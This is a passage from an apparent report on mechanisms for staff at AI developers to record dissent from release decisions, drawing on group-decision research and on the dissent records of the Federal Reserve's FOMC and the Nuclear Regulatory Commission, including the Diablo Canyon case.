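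Two features of the experiment make it a poor match for a stand-aside. The decision had to be unanimous, so the other members could not ignore a dissenter, but managers who can approve a release despite an objection could skip the extra ten minutes of discussion. Members also disagreed before the discussion, so their disagreement could change it, whereas an objection recorded after everyone has finished talking comes too late to do so. Butler and Rothstein's order of steps, with concerns first and stand-asides last, would avoid the timing problem.

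### Real dissenters and devil's advocates

A company could spare its staff the risk of objecting by appointing somebody to argue against every release. Nemeth and her colleagues compared this kind of *devil's advocate* with a person who really disagrees. Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018) describes one experiment. Participants considered a case about compensation and read arguments that seemed to come from other people, though the experimenters had prepared them all. Two of these people always shared the participant's preference for a low award. A third, person B, either agreed or argued for a high award. When B argued for a high award, some participants believed that B meant it and others knew that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate, but B's arguments were the same.

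Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a devil's advocate tended to think of more support for the view they already held, instead of considering the question more widely. In a second experiment, published in 2001, Nemeth and two colleagues varied what participants knew about the advocate's real opinion, and judged the number and quality of the solutions participants proposed. Real dissent led to better results than any version of the devil's advocate.

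On this evidence, who objects matters as well as what they say. Nemeth thinks this is because nobody can properly argue with a person who is pretending. This favours a voluntary stand-aside over a rota of critics, and counts against setting a target for the number of stand-asides. If managers wanted at least one per release as proof of a healthy culture, colleagues would soon suspect that whoever stood aside was pretending.

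Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, however, cite two reviews that found that appointing a devil's advocate improved group decisions, although they suspect that the structured debate may have caused the improvement. They also doubt that results from people who read a dissenting view by themselves, as Nemeth's participants did, apply to people arguing face to face. A company with no real dissenters in the room may still benefit from appointing a critic.

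### Do people speak more when they can block?

The experiments so far give some support to a stand-aside option. Research on voting rules is less favourable. It suggests that people may speak up when the group needs their agreement, and that a right to speak may not be enough on its own.

Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, put 470 people into 94 groups of five. Each group discussed how to share out money that its members would later earn by correcting spelling mistakes, and then voted by secret ballot. The researchers varied the number of women in each group and rolled dice to decide whether the group needed a majority or a unanimous vote. They recorded each member on a separate audio track to measure how long each person spoke, with an equal share being 20% of the speaking time.

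| Whose speaking time | Unanimous rule | Majority rule |
|---|---|---|
| A woman with four men | 17.9% | 13.0% |
| A man with four women | 28.9% | 18.3% |
| Each of four women with one man, on average | 17.8% | 20.4% |

A person who was the only one of their sex in a group spoke more under the unanimous rule than under majority rule. For a lone woman, the difference was little more than a minute in an average discussion of 25 minutes, but it closed most of the gap between her and the men. Karpowitz and colleagues explain that members expect to hear from everyone when every vote is needed. Under majority rule, the minority knows that the group can decide without them.

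Members who spoke more also received more votes when the researchers asked afterwards who had been most influential. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant examined how members interrupted one another in a large randomised experiment. Under majority rule with few women, the balance of interruptions went against the women, who then seemed less influential both to themselves and to others. Under the unanimous rule, the balance was in the women's favour.

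A serious problem for a stand-aside without a veto is that managers who can proceed over an objection have less reason to draw it out, and staff have less reason to expect a hearing. De Dreu and West (2001) argue in *Minority dissent and team innovation* that minority dissent in work teams leads to innovation only where members take a large part in decisions. Staff who may object but take no part in the decision would not meet that condition.

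The speaking-time experiment does not settle the matter, however. It measured how long people talked, not how often they objected, and a woman among four men may have agreed with all of them. Only 19 groups had a lone woman. All participants were white, because the researchers did not have enough groups to also study race. Karpowitz and colleagues acknowledge that a unanimous rule can pressure a minority to give in at the end, so a group could hear more from its doubters and still record less dissent. Both rules also gave every participant a vote, whereas an employee at a release review may have none, which could make silence more common than it was under majority rule.

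Other experiments suggest that the voting rule matters less when people can talk freely. *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (Goeree and Yariv, 2011) compared simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity in groups whose members had either shared or conflicting interests. The rules produced clearly different results without discussion, but when members could talk first, the differences shrank and decisions improved under all three rules. If this held at an AI developer, a good discussion could achieve much of what a veto does.

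But participants in that experiment could talk for free. At work, a person who prolongs a meeting uses up colleagues' time and perhaps their patience. Puca, Saral and Sepe (2023), in *The Value of Consensus*, therefore charged some groups for talking. Groups of five guessed which of two boxes a computer had picked, one with seven blue balls and three red, the other with three blue and seven red. Each member drew one ball from the picked box, which gave a 70% chance of guessing correctly. A group that combined all five draws would be right about 84% of the time. A correct decision earned each member 100 units, and in some sessions talking cost each member 20 or 60 units a minute.

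The researchers compared three rules, which also controlled who could start and end a conversation:

| Rule | Needed to choose a box | Needed to start talking | Needed to stop talking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 3 votes | 3 members | 3 members |
| Consensus | All 5 votes for the same box | 1 member | All 5 members |
| Veto | All 5 for red; otherwise blue wins | All 5 members | 1 member |

When talk was free, groups talked a lot under every rule, and majority and consensus groups made good decisions about equally often. Majority and veto groups talked less often when they had to pay to talk, but consensus groups kept talking. In a 2022 summary of the experiment, Puca and colleagues report that only one of 640 consensus groups chose not to talk. Consensus groups were also the most likely to avoid a wrong decision, though their members did not always earn more, because they had paid for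 longer conversations.

The veto groups are the most informative about a stand-aside option. Any member could block red by voting for blue, much as a member of a consensus group can block a proposal. Yet veto groups talked less than consensus groups when talk was costly, and they made the fewest good decisions. The power to block was evidently not enough to make people talk. In consensus groups, by contrast, any member could open a discussion, and nobody could close it until all five agreed.

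Part of this result follows from arithmetic. If each member independently has a 60% chance of wanting to talk, at least one of five will want to in 99% of groups, at least three in 68%, and all five in 8%. Groups would therefore talk far more often under the consensus rule even if the rule did not change what anyone wanted. This is encouraging for an AI developer, which could let any member of a release review open a discussion, and keep it open for a reasonable time, without letting anyone stop the release.

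Such a right might still achieve less than it did in the experiment. When talk was costly, 61% of the messages in consensus groups were about co-ordinating on a decision, compared with 22% in majority groups. Members had a strong reason to win one another over, because a group that failed to agree earned almost nothing. Managers who don't need agreement could sit through the discussion and then approve the release. But staff may have more need to talk than the majority groups did. Members of those groups could combine their information simply by voting for the colour they had drawn, while staff have no vote when managers decide alone.

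Theorists also disagree about whether a power to block brings out information. Mathis (2011) notes that unanimity seems to give people the best reason to share what they know, but that a model by David Austen-Smith and Timothy Feddersen implies the opposite. Mathis changed the model so that members could support their statements with evidence others can check, and Karpowitz and colleagues report that a unanimous rule then leads members to share everything. Test results are evidence of this kind, but an engineer's feeling that a model is behaving oddly isn't. A veto might therefore bring out data more than hunches, and a company without one would need some other way to get people to share both.

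Researchers could test the stand-aside directly without much difficulty. Each group would have a leader who makes the decision and one member who alone knows a fact that counts against the leader's choice. One set of groups would have no way to record dissent, a second would let members record it, and a third would also require the leader to answer it. Comparing how often the fact came out in each set would show how much the record adds, and how much the reply adds to that.

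### What happens when managers ask and then ignore the answer?

Companies often consult staff because people who have had a say tend to feel respected and to see the decision as fair. Managers who invite staff to speak but don't intend to consider the answer can still gain this goodwill, as long as staff don't notice. Gerdien de Vries, a Dutch researcher, and two colleagues call this kind of invitation *pseudo voice* and studied what happens when staff do notice.

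*If you have no intention of considering employee suggestions, then don't ask* (de Vries, 2015) reports a survey of 137 employees and 14 managers at a Dutch healthcare organisation. Employees who thought managers disregarded their views spoke up less, and their teams had more conflict. A stand-aside option could therefore do harm beyond wasting time if managers ignored the objections it recorded. Staff who concluded that nobody read the record might also stop raising problems in ordinary meetings.

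A survey of one organisation cannot establish that pseudo voice caused the silence, because people in quarrelsome teams may be quicker to believe that managers ignore them. The survey also measured employees' perceptions of whether managers considered their views, and those perceptions can be wrong in either direction. Staff cannot distinguish a manager who thinks hard about an objection and then rejects it without explanation from one who never read it.

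Research on fairness suggests that being heard has mixed effects. *Procedural justice*, a history of the field, traces the field to research on legal disputes in the 1970s, which found that people cared about how others reached a decision as well as about the result. In the 1980s, Robert Folger and others brought the idea into the study of organisations. Folger's work from 1977 onwards is also associated with the *frustration effect*, in which people who have had a say may resent a bad result more than if nobody had asked them, because speaking gave them reason to hope.

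Companies may still have reason to ask staff for objections. *An integrative framework* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996) reviews research on the subject and argues that a procedure and its result each affect how people react to the other. A tester who stands aside and sees the release go ahead has had a bad result. Whether the tester feels respected or cheated may then depend on how managers handled the objection, which a company can control.

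The simple model from the start of the report can illustrate how quickly employees might stop using a record that the company ignores. At the model's starting values, an employee stands aside only if the chance of changing the decision is above 5%, and at first believes it to be 10%. Suppose this belief carries as much weight as having watched ten objections, one of which succeeded. After ten more objections that change nothing, the employee's estimate falls to one in twenty, or 5%, and standing aside is no longer worthwhile. If a new employee's belief carries only a fifth of that weight, two failures are enough to lower the estimate to 5%. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that newcomers would give up first, and that the company's handling of the first few stand-asides would matter most.

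Answering an objection could slow this decline even when the release goes ahead. Suppose managers reply that the company has already run the test the employee asked for, and attach the results. The employee learns why this objection failed and has little reason to think the next one will. A standard paragraph thanking the employee for the contribution doesn't explain why the objection failed, and may confirm the suspicion that nobody read it.

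## The Federal Reserve: named dissents and published transcripts

For decades, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has recorded disagreements that did not stop a decision. Its Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) meets about eight times a year to set a target for short-term interest rates. It publishes the names of members who vote against the decision and what they wanted instead.

A full committee has 19 members. Seven are governors in Washington, whom the US president nominates and the Senate confirms, and twelve are presidents of regional Reserve Banks. All of them attend and speak, but only twelve vote: the governors, the president of the New York bank, and four of the other eleven presidents, who take turns. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) describes how meetings ran under Alan Greenspan, chair from 1987 to 2006. Members first discussed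 the economy, and Greenspan said little. Staff then set out policy options without recommending one, Greenspan said what he wanted, the others responded, and the committee voted.

Dissenters can also explain themselves at greater length. In July 2026, the committee left rates unchanged by nine votes to three. Two days later Neel Kashkari, president of the Minneapolis bank, published his reasons for dissenting in *Statement on My FOMC Dissent* (Kashkari, 2026). He wrote that he would have raised the target by a quarter of a percentage point because inflation had been above the Federal Reserve's 2% goal for more than five years. A dissent of this kind is much like a stand-aside with a reason attached, because one dissenter cannot stop the decision, although a majority of seven could.

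### How often members dissent

*Making sense of dissents* (Thornton and Wheelock, 2014) compiles the record of dissents from 1936 to 2013. Dissents were rare for the first twenty years, became more common from the late 1950s, and rose sharply in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when inflation and unemployment were both unusually high. At other times, the number of dissents did not track either inflation or unemployment. Dissents made up 8% of votes between 1966 and 1990 and 7.5% between 1989 and 1997, or roughly one dissenter per meeting. Governors then almost stopped dissenting. In *The Fed Suffers From Too Much Groupthink*, Thornton (2021) recalls that he and Wheelock found only two dissents by governors after 1995.

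Dissent has recently returned, as these five meetings show:

| Meeting | Dissents | What the dissenters wanted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2 | One wanted a bigger cut, one no cut |
| December 2025 | 3 | One wanted a bigger cut, two no cut |
| April 2026 | 4 | One wanted a cut, three objected to a hint of future cuts |
| July 2026 | 3 | A rise |
| October 2026 | 2 | A rise |

The April total was the highest in decades, according to Axios' *Fed holds rates steady amid the most dissents in decades* (2026). Lisa Cook, a governor whom President Trump has tried to fire, was one of the October dissenters. According to Gioino's *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented* (2026), Cook had never dissented before, and no governor and regional president had dissented on the same side for 34 years.

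It is hard to tell whether these dissents changed anything. The three July dissenters wanted higher rates, and by October the target was a quarter of a point higher. But consumer prices had risen 3.7% in the year to September, so the majority may have come to share the dissenters' worry about inflation without being influenced by the dissents. The FOMC also has no duty to reply to dissents, so there is no written answer to check for their effect.

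### Members who disagree but vote yes

The published votes leave out much of the disagreement. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, read the transcripts of meetings from 1989 to 1997 and noted whether each member agreed aloud with the interest rate Greenspan proposed. By her corrected figures, voters disagreed aloud 11.8% of the time but cast only 7.5% of their votes against the decision (about 86 spoken disagreements and 55 dissents). The real gap is probably wider, because some of the dissents may have been about the committee's signal on future rates, which voters disputed more often than the rate itself.

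Meade suggests several reasons why a member might object and then vote yes. The disagreement may be too small to justify a formal dissent. The member may think that many dissents would weaken the Federal Reserve, or that the chair, who has to defend the decision before Congress, deserves support. Or the member may have spoken mainly to influence the next meeting. An AI developer should therefore expect its count of stand-asides to understate disagreement, even if nobody is afraid to stand aside.

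Members without a vote were more outspoken than voters, disagreeing with Greenspan's proposed rate 19.3% of the time. This is encouraging for staff who would have no vote in a release review, and it contrasts with the experiments in which people spoke more when the group needed their agreement. However, the non-voters were all regional presidents, while many of the voters were governors who worked in Washington alongside Greenspan. Non-voters also never had to decide whether to follow their words with a formal dissent.

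Presidents without a vote can still make their opposition known. When the committee cut rates in December 2025, several of them signalled that they were against it. Bloomberg's *‘Silent Dissents’ Reveal Growing Fed Resistance to Powell’s Cuts* (2025) describes them as a much larger group than the dissenting voters. A record limited to people with a formal say would have left out their objections.

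### What a dissent costs

In *How Monetary Policy Is Made*, Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues (2023) offer another reason why members hold back, which is that the committee's decisions follow the chair's wishes more closely than theirs. They read the transcripts of 268 meetings between 1966 and 1990, when members did not expect publication, and recorded the interest rate each person wanted. If the chair wanted a change one percentage point larger, the decision tended to be more than 0.8 points larger. The link was about half as strong for governors and weaker still for regional presidents.

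A member's link to the decision also weakened by almost 20% for each time the member had dissented in the previous four meetings. Howes and colleagues interpret this as punishment, in which the committee, led by its chair, listens less to members who dissent. They acknowledge that members may instead dissent only once they see the committee moving away from them, in which case they would have lost influence anyway.

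If punishment is the right explanation, the stand-aside is less likely to work. In the simple model at the start of the report, even a small penalty for being seen as an obstructor eliminated the gain from standing aside. FOMC members may have faced such a penalty despite their fixed terms and public standing.

The size of a disagreement had little effect on whether a member dissented. A member who wanted a rate a full percentage point away from the committee's average preference, a very large gap, was only about six percentage points more likely to dissent. Who chaired the committee mattered at least as much. Members were almost 12 points more likely to dissent under William Miller than under William McChesney Martin. Howes and colleagues also expect more dissent when a chair is about to leave and can no longer punish anyone. The four dissents of April 2026, a few weeks before Jerome Powell's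 term as chair ended, fit that prediction, but the three in July do not, since they came at his successor's second meeting. At an AI developer, the number of stand-asides could likewise depend heavily on who runs the release review, so a fall might mean only that a less tolerant manager had taken over.

### The discovery of the transcripts

Staff had taped FOMC meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes. Until 1993, members believed that staff later erased the tapes and that no word-for-word record survived. Staff did record over the tapes, but they first typed up the discussion and kept a copy.

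Henry Gonzalez, a member of Congress, was angry about the Federal Reserve's secrecy and was pressing it to disclose more. On 15 October 1993, on a conference call to prepare for a hearing, most members of the Federal Open Market Committee learned that transcripts of their meetings existed. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay. It did not formally extend the policy to future meetings until February 1995, but from November 1993 members spoke expecting that anyone would eventually be able to read what they said.

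Greenspan had warned Congress that members could not test ideas on one another, and reject many of them, if their half-formed thoughts would soon be public. He feared that the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

Researchers could test his prediction because the change came suddenly and from outside, and transcripts existed for meetings before and after it. In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) modeled how willing committee members would be to disagree in private and in public if they had *career concerns*, meaning that their prospects depended on how able outsiders thought they were. They tested the model on what FOMC members had said and found that members became less likely to voice disagreement with Greenspan after 1993.

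A before-and-after comparison cannot show that the transcripts were responsible. The economy changed in those years, President Clinton appointed governors with more academic backgrounds, and Greenspan's authority may have grown. The governors also vote among themselves, outside the FOMC, on regulations, bank mergers and budgets. According to the Star Tribune, dissents in those votes fell from an average of 21 a year in 1986–1993 to five a year in 1994–1997, and then to none for ten years. The October 1993 discovery concerned FOMC meetings, not these votes, so something else was probably discouraging governors from dissenting at the same time.

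### Newer members prepared more and debated less

Hansen and colleagues tried to address this problem by comparing newer members with longer-serving ones. Newer members should have stronger career concerns, because outsiders know less about their ability. If publication changed how members behaved, it should have changed newer members most. A recession or a change in the committee's general habits should affect everybody, so it would have little effect on the difference between the two groups.

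The study covers the 19 people who were members at the time of the discovery, from four years before it to four years after. Software counted words, statements, questions and numbers, and sorted what members said into topics. The table shows how a newer member changed after 1993, compared with a colleague who had 20 more years in the Federal Reserve.

| Per member, per meeting | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of policy |
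|---|---|---|
| Numbers cited | 4.2 more | 1.6 more |
| Statements made | No clear difference | 1.6 fewer |
| Questions asked | No clear difference | 0.5 fewer |
| Topics | Less like those of colleagues | Narrower range |

Newer members withdrew considerably from the policy discussion, in which the average member had made 6.3 statements and asked about 1.4 questions before the change. They said no fewer words overall, but delivered their views in a few long statements. In the discussion of the economy, for which members could prepare, they brought more data and raised subjects their colleagues had not. Hansen and colleagues conclude that publication gave members a reason to prepare and made them more cautious once the chair had stated a position.

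The evidence on dissent itself is weaker. Hansen and colleagues used the topics each member discussed to estimate how likely that member was to be disagreeing, and found that newer members became slightly more likely to go along with Greenspan. When they used Meade and Stasavage's direct record of spoken disagreement, the difference between newer and longer-serving members was in the same direction but not statistically significant. The fall in statements and questions is better established. Greenspan's influence over the governors is also unlikely to explain that fall, since excluding every governor except the chair made the main results stronger.

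Hansen and colleagues also tried to measure which effect was larger. They counted members as influential if colleagues, and Greenspan in particular, later took up the topics they had raised. By this measure newer members gained influence after 1993, which suggests that better preparation outweighed the caution. But a colleague can take up a topic in order to disagree, and the researchers do not claim that interest-rate decisions improved. In a release review, better-prepared statements would be useful but may not make up for greater caution, because an unasked question could be the one that would have exposed a fault in the model.

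### Recording positions or recording deliberation

The FOMC published dissenting votes both before and after 1993, but after 1993 members also expected outsiders to read everything they had said before the vote. A transcript can affect people quite differently from a voting record, because it exposes every guess, question and change of mind, whereas a voting record lists only each person's final position and perhaps the reasons for it.

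Suppose a tester at an AI developer has seen a model behave oddly in three test runs out of a thousand. The behavior may be a sign of something dangerous or a fault in the test. If software is transcribing the meeting, raising the suspicion puts the tester's name on it, even if a colleague refutes it a minute later. It is safer for the tester to keep quiet until there is more evidence. If the company records only final positions, the tester can mention the odd runs, hear what others know about them, and then decide whether to stand aside. If the doubt turns out to be mistaken, the tester can drop it and it won't be on record.

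Hansen and colleagues draw a similar reason from theories of career concerns. People who are unsure of their own ability tend to copy the group, because being wrong alone looks worse than being wrong together. People who are sure of their ability may exaggerate their differences to look clever. Publication strengthens both tendencies. Early doubts about an AI model often come from people who are unsure whether they have understood what they saw, so publishing a full transcript would probably discourage them more than it would embolden the confident.

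Recording positions but not the debate may still bring some of the improvement in preparation, because someone who has to sign a written reason has cause to check it first. At the Bank of England, the Monetary Policy Committee debates freely on one day, and on another its members read out prepared statements explaining their positions. In 2015 the bank committed to publishing transcripts of the statements after eight years, but not of the debate.

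Recording less also has a drawback, because after an accident investigators would want to know about doubts that people raised and then dropped, particularly if they dropped them under pressure. But a complete transcript may not capture those doubts either, because people can talk elsewhere. Even at the Federal Reserve, which takes its formal meetings seriously, the chair visited governors one by one in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. A company that transcribed its release reviews could find that people had started having the real argument outside them.

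The 1993 episode cannot show how many objections a record of positions brings out, because the FOMC already kept one. It does support the narrower conclusion that adding a verbatim record can make less established people quieter in debate. The claim that a list of signed positions avoids this harm rests mostly on reasoning, and the gap Meade found between spoken disagreement and formal dissent suggests that having to sign also discourages some objections.

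### How far the comparison goes

FOMC members are usually much better protected than the staff of an AI developer. A governor's full term is 14 years and a regional president's is five. Cook could vote against the majority six days before an election while the US president was trying to remove her. But this protection does not remove all caution. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis bank, said that a young, career-minded president with a family to feed "tends to be more moderate in his opposition to Governors".

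Voting members also have equal votes, so the chair, unlike a manager who decides alone, has some reason to keep a dissenter's goodwill for the next decision. FOMC members are also public figures who give speeches and can win respect outside the committee for a dissent that proves right. A tester whose objection stays in an internal file may get no such recognition.

FOMC members changed how they spoke because strangers would read the transcripts five years later. At an AI developer, an employee's own managers could read a full transcript the same afternoon, so the effect might be stronger.

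Another difference is that a committee member who loses a vote can argue the case again at the next meeting, usually about six weeks later, when there is new data and the committee can still change the interest rate. This makes it easier to let a decision pass with a recorded dissent. A tester who stands aside from an irreversible release, such as publishing a model's weights, has no later chance to get it reversed.

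## The Nuclear Regulatory Commission: dissent with a duty to reply

The FOMC publishes its dissents, but nobody has to answer them. At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the country's commercial reactors, managers must address a formal dissent, usually before the decision takes effect. Staff can file a *non-concurrence* against a draft document or a *Differing Professional Opinion* against a position the agency has already adopted, but neither gives them a veto. At an AI developer, the equivalents would be an objection at the release review and one raised once the model is in use.

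### Refusing to sign a draft

Before the NRC issues a document, it sends the draft round a list of staff, who sign to show that they concur. The NRC (2006) introduced an agency-wide procedure for people who would not sign, at first as an interim policy. The NRC (2020) set out a revised version in Management Directive 10.158, which works as follows:

1. The employee discusses the disagreement informally, unless special circumstances prevent it. If that fails and the draft is already circulating for signature, the employee gives notice and normally submits a form within five business days.
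2. On the form, the employee explains the objection, its likely effect on the agency's work and any alternatives. The employee can tick one box to request a written evaluation and another to ask management to consider making the form public.
3. A programme manager checks that the employee is eligible, and may arrange a meeting with the decision-maker to settle the matter quickly. If they agree, the employee can withdraw the objection.
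4. The employee's supervisor reads and signs the form, and can join the non-concurrence.
5. A senior executive, normally the manager above the person who will sign the document, appoints a coordinator. The coordinator summarises the issues, lets the employee correct the summary, and writes an evaluation that an independent reader could follow. If the agency changes nothing, the coordinator records why.
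6. Everyone on the list receives the completed form. Anyone who has already signed the draft may withdraw their signature.
7. The executive signs the form, and the agency can then issue the document.

The directive sets no fixed deadline for a reply, but the agency normally cannot issue the document until the review is finished, so a manager who wants it issued has a good reason to deal with the objection. In rare cases the signer can go ahead sooner, after consulting the director of the Office of Enforcement, who runs the programme. A non-concurrence is stronger than an ordinary stand-aside because it can delay a decision, though it cannot stop it. Reviews have historically taken 59 business days, or nearly 12 weeks. Few AI developers would accept that delay before a release, and a manager might see little difference between it and a veto.

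Step 6 lets colleagues learn of the objection while they can still act on it. In the Asch experiments, one open dissenter made it easier for others to disagree, and here a reviewer who signed despite private doubts gets a second chance to raise them. The directive also lets the person signing the document invite a formal objection from someone who has only objected in conversation, which may help employees who would otherwise feel they were interrupting.

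Other parts of the procedure are weaker. The NRC owes a written evaluation only to an employee who ticks the box. For anyone else, the supervisor signs that they have read the objection, and the executive signs that they have considered it. The signatures record that the objection reached somebody, but not why it failed. Employees must also carry out any work the decision gives them, unlike members of a consensus group who stand aside and refuse to help.

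An employee who disagrees with a draft can also ask to be taken off the list of signatories, and their name then does not appear on the official copy. The supervisor must tell the other signatories about the disagreement, but nobody has to answer it. Managers may not remove people to stop them from objecting, but they cannot prevent an employee from choosing removal to avoid trouble. Someone who might have filed a non-concurrence could therefore settle for this option. It would be an even milder substitute than the one Sheeran saw among Quakers, whose names were recorded in the minutes.

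### Challenging a position after the agency has adopted it

Management Directive 10.159 (NRC, 2023) lets employees and contractors file a Differing Professional Opinion once the agency has issued a document. They describe the agency's position, explain what is wrong with it and what may happen if it stands, and can suggest experts to review the objection.

The review panel normally has three members, including one from the employee's list if the employee supplied one. The chair is a senior manager or adviser, usually from another office. Panel members must not have authority over the employee, and as far as possible they should not have worked on the disputed position. They agree on a summary of the issues with the employee and then investigate. They may not consider the employee's qualifications or possible motives, which gives the employee some protection against being labelled a troublemaker,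 as the MBA students feared they would be.

The independent panel's report is only advisory. The head of the office or region that produced the disputed document, or a deputy, normally makes the decision and must send it to the employee in writing, with reasons. The official who decides may therefore be defending their own office's work. An employee who is still dissatisfied has 15 business days to make one final appeal. It goes to the executive director for operations, the agency's senior staff manager, or to the commissioners who head the agency if the office reports directly to them.

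The NRC keeps the case file for 30 years. The employee can ask for the file to be published and have their name removed from the public version, but management decides whether to publish. An employee who does not want to be identified can also ask a manager to submit the opinion and relay messages. The manager knows who the employee is, so the panel can still ask questions through the manager. The NRC warns that it may not always be able to protect the employee's identity.

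| | Non-concurrence | Differing Professional Opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Draft | Adopted position |
| Who can use it | Employees who write, contribute to, review or sign the draft | Most employees and contractors |
| Who investigates | A coordinator | A panel, normally of three |
| Who decides | Normally the executive above the document's signer | Normally the head of the responsible office or region |
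| Written reply | If the employee asks for one | Yes |
| Appeal | None, but the employee can then file a Differing Professional Opinion | Yes, for employees only |
| Time before March 2026 | Historically 59 business days | Target of 135 business days, which the NRC did not always meet |
| Target since March 2026 | 11–15 business days | 11–21 business days |

Under the 2023 timetable, an employee who lost and appealed could expect to wait up to 227 business days, or about ten and a half months, for a final answer: 135 days for the decision, 15 to file the appeal and 77 for the appeal. A reactor runs for decades, so it will still be there after that wait. If a tester at an AI developer had to wait that long, customers could have used the model for most of a year, and the developer might already have replaced it.

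### Few objections, and a faster timetable

Staff use the two channels about ten times a year or fewer, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), while the agency makes thousands of decisions. Even if it made only 2,000, ten objections would be one for every 200 decisions. Non-concurrence may once have been more common, since the scale on an NRC chart of yearly filings from 2007 to 2019 runs up to 25.

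A low number of filings doesn't show whether informal discussion settles most disagreements, as the NRC intends, or people keep quiet. The count also leaves out anyone who dropped an objection before filing it or asked to be removed from the list of signatories.

Nuclear News gives no figure for how many of these objections changed a decision. For non-concurrences, the NRC does record how each case ended on the cover sheet of the form. The employee may have signed after all, continued to object, welcomed some changes while still objecting, or asked to end the process, or the agency may have withdrawn the document. An AI developer could easily use the same list and would then know what share of its stand-asides had led to changes. That share is hard to estimate from public documents, because successful objections are less visible in them. If the NRC satisfies an employee who then signs, the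 official copy doesn't show that the employee ever objected.

In 2026, the agency's staff proposed new criteria for deciding whether an inspector's finding is more than minor. Their paper to the commissioners mentions that somebody filed a non-concurrence about this screening. The commissioners approved the criteria on 25 March, according to the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026). The objection reached the top of the agency but failed to stop the proposal, though it may have changed the draft earlier.

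The NRC's leaders had by then decided that the channels were too slow. Mike King, the executive director for operations, told Nuclear News that the agency had been "pretty slow" and that many of the issues were "not all that safety significant". The ADVANCE Act, passed in 2024, required the agency to keep a dissent's effect on decisions and schedules in proportion to its safety significance. In October 2025 the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a think tank that favours advanced reactors, likewise recommended scaling replies to safety significance.

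Under the changes that took effect on 6 March 2026, staff first rank each dissent by its importance to safety and check whether the agency has already dealt with the same issue. Its reviewers work on nothing else until they finish. In two trials with non-concurrences, the agency took an average of 7.5 business days, nearly 87% less than before.

These targets are close to what an AI developer could accept. A faster reply also helps the dissenter, who spends less time as the person holding everybody up. But the 2023 directive gave the panel alone 75 business days to write its report, and the whole process is now meant to take at most 21. Some of that time is saved because people no longer fit the work around their other duties. Two trials are too few to show whether the rest is saved by investigating less thoroughly, and neither tested a Differing Professional Opinion.

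The ranking also has a weakness. Staff decide how significant a dissent is before they investigate it, but its significance is often what the dissenter and the agency disagree about. If an employee says that three strange results deserve more attention, staff could rank the results as minor and so give the objection only a brief review.

### Michael Peck and the earthquake faults

Diablo Canyon is a two-reactor nuclear plant on the coast of central California. Michael Peck was the top NRC official on site for five years, according to Power Magazine's *Seismic Specter Arises Again at Diablo Canyon*. In 2011 the plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), sent the NRC a new study of the local geology. In his dissent (NRC, *Differing Professional Opinion*), Peck wrote that the study found three nearby faults capable of shaking the ground significantly harder than assumed in the plant's *design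 basis*. The design basis is the set of conditions a plant must withstand under its licence. For earthquakes, it includes a level of shaking after which the reactors must still be able to shut down safely.

Peck concluded that PG&E was running the plant outside its licence, which PG&E had asked to change. The Committee to Bridge the Gap (2014), a group critical of the NRC, told the US Senate that the request fell short of the agency's requirements in scores of places, and that the NRC rejected it but let the plant keep running. Peck began using the internal channels in 2012. He filed a non-concurrence and then, on 19 July 2013, a Differing Professional Opinion, in which he argued that the plant should shut down until PG&E could show that it met the licence.

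A summary in the Santa Barbara Independent's *Diablo's Former Inspector Explains* describes the danger he saw as a gradual loss of safety margin and notes no immediate or significant safety issue. Under the 2026 rules, the NRC might well have ranked such a dissent low.

The review panel ruled against him, according to New Times, a newspaper in San Luis Obispo. It upheld the view of the NRC and PG&E that the plant's existing licence already covered the strongest shaking that the Shoreline fault, discovered in 2008, could produce. Peck appealed. The NRC published its response on 10 September 2014, according to New Times' *Solid Ground*, nearly 14 months after he had filed his dissent, and the reactors kept running.

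Peck had asked the NRC to publish his dissent, but in the summer of 2014 the campaign group Friends of the Earth (2014) complained that the agency still had not done so. The group obtained a copy and posted it, and the Associated Press reported the story a day after an earthquake struck Napa, also in California. The NRC published its response the following month. The timing suggests that publicity sped up publication, though the appeal may have been finished by then anyway.

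Peck had a fairly good opinion of the process. Five days after the NRC's response came out, he wrote in *Summary of the Diablo Canyon Differing Profession Opinion (DPO)* (Peck, 2014) that "the agency carefully considered my recommendations". This fits the research on procedural fairness, but it is also one man's public statement about his employer.

Citing internal NRC emails and memos, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Diablo Canyon* contends that there was little doubt Peck was correct. In its account, PG&E had not fully evaluated whether an earthquake on the Shoreline fault could damage vital parts of the plant, and its related evaluations had used methods that the NRC did not accept. The group is a long-standing critic of the agency, and the panel had the advantage of examining the matter in detail. But the dispute continued after the NRC had met its duty to reply, so an outsider could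 not treat the reply as proof that the plant was safe.

When a Santa Barbara Independent journalist called an NRC spokeswoman about Peck's earlier non-concurrence, she answered, "We resolved that issue a long time ago." Peck had not changed his mind, and he later filed the stronger kind of dissent about the same plant. By "resolved" she seems to have meant that the agency had finished with the objection. The IETF's standard is stricter, since Resnick would ask whether the group had addressed the point.

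By the time the dissent became public, Peck was in Chattanooga, Tennessee, teaching reactor technology for the NRC. The newspaper called this a "self-imposed exile", and none of these accounts shows that a manager forced him to leave. But his colleagues could see that the best-known dissenter had lost his case and no longer inspected the plant. Morrison and Milliken's work suggests that seeing this can frighten people, whether or not the lost case and the job change are connected.

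Some NRC engineers have gone outside both formal channels and petitioned their own agency about an electrical fault. A petition makes the objection public, whereas the NRC restricts access to the records of a Differing Professional Opinion until the case is closed. But engineers who petition give up review by an independent panel. Their choice suggests that dissenters sometimes want other things more than a guaranteed reply from management.

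### Did the duty to reply overcome fear?

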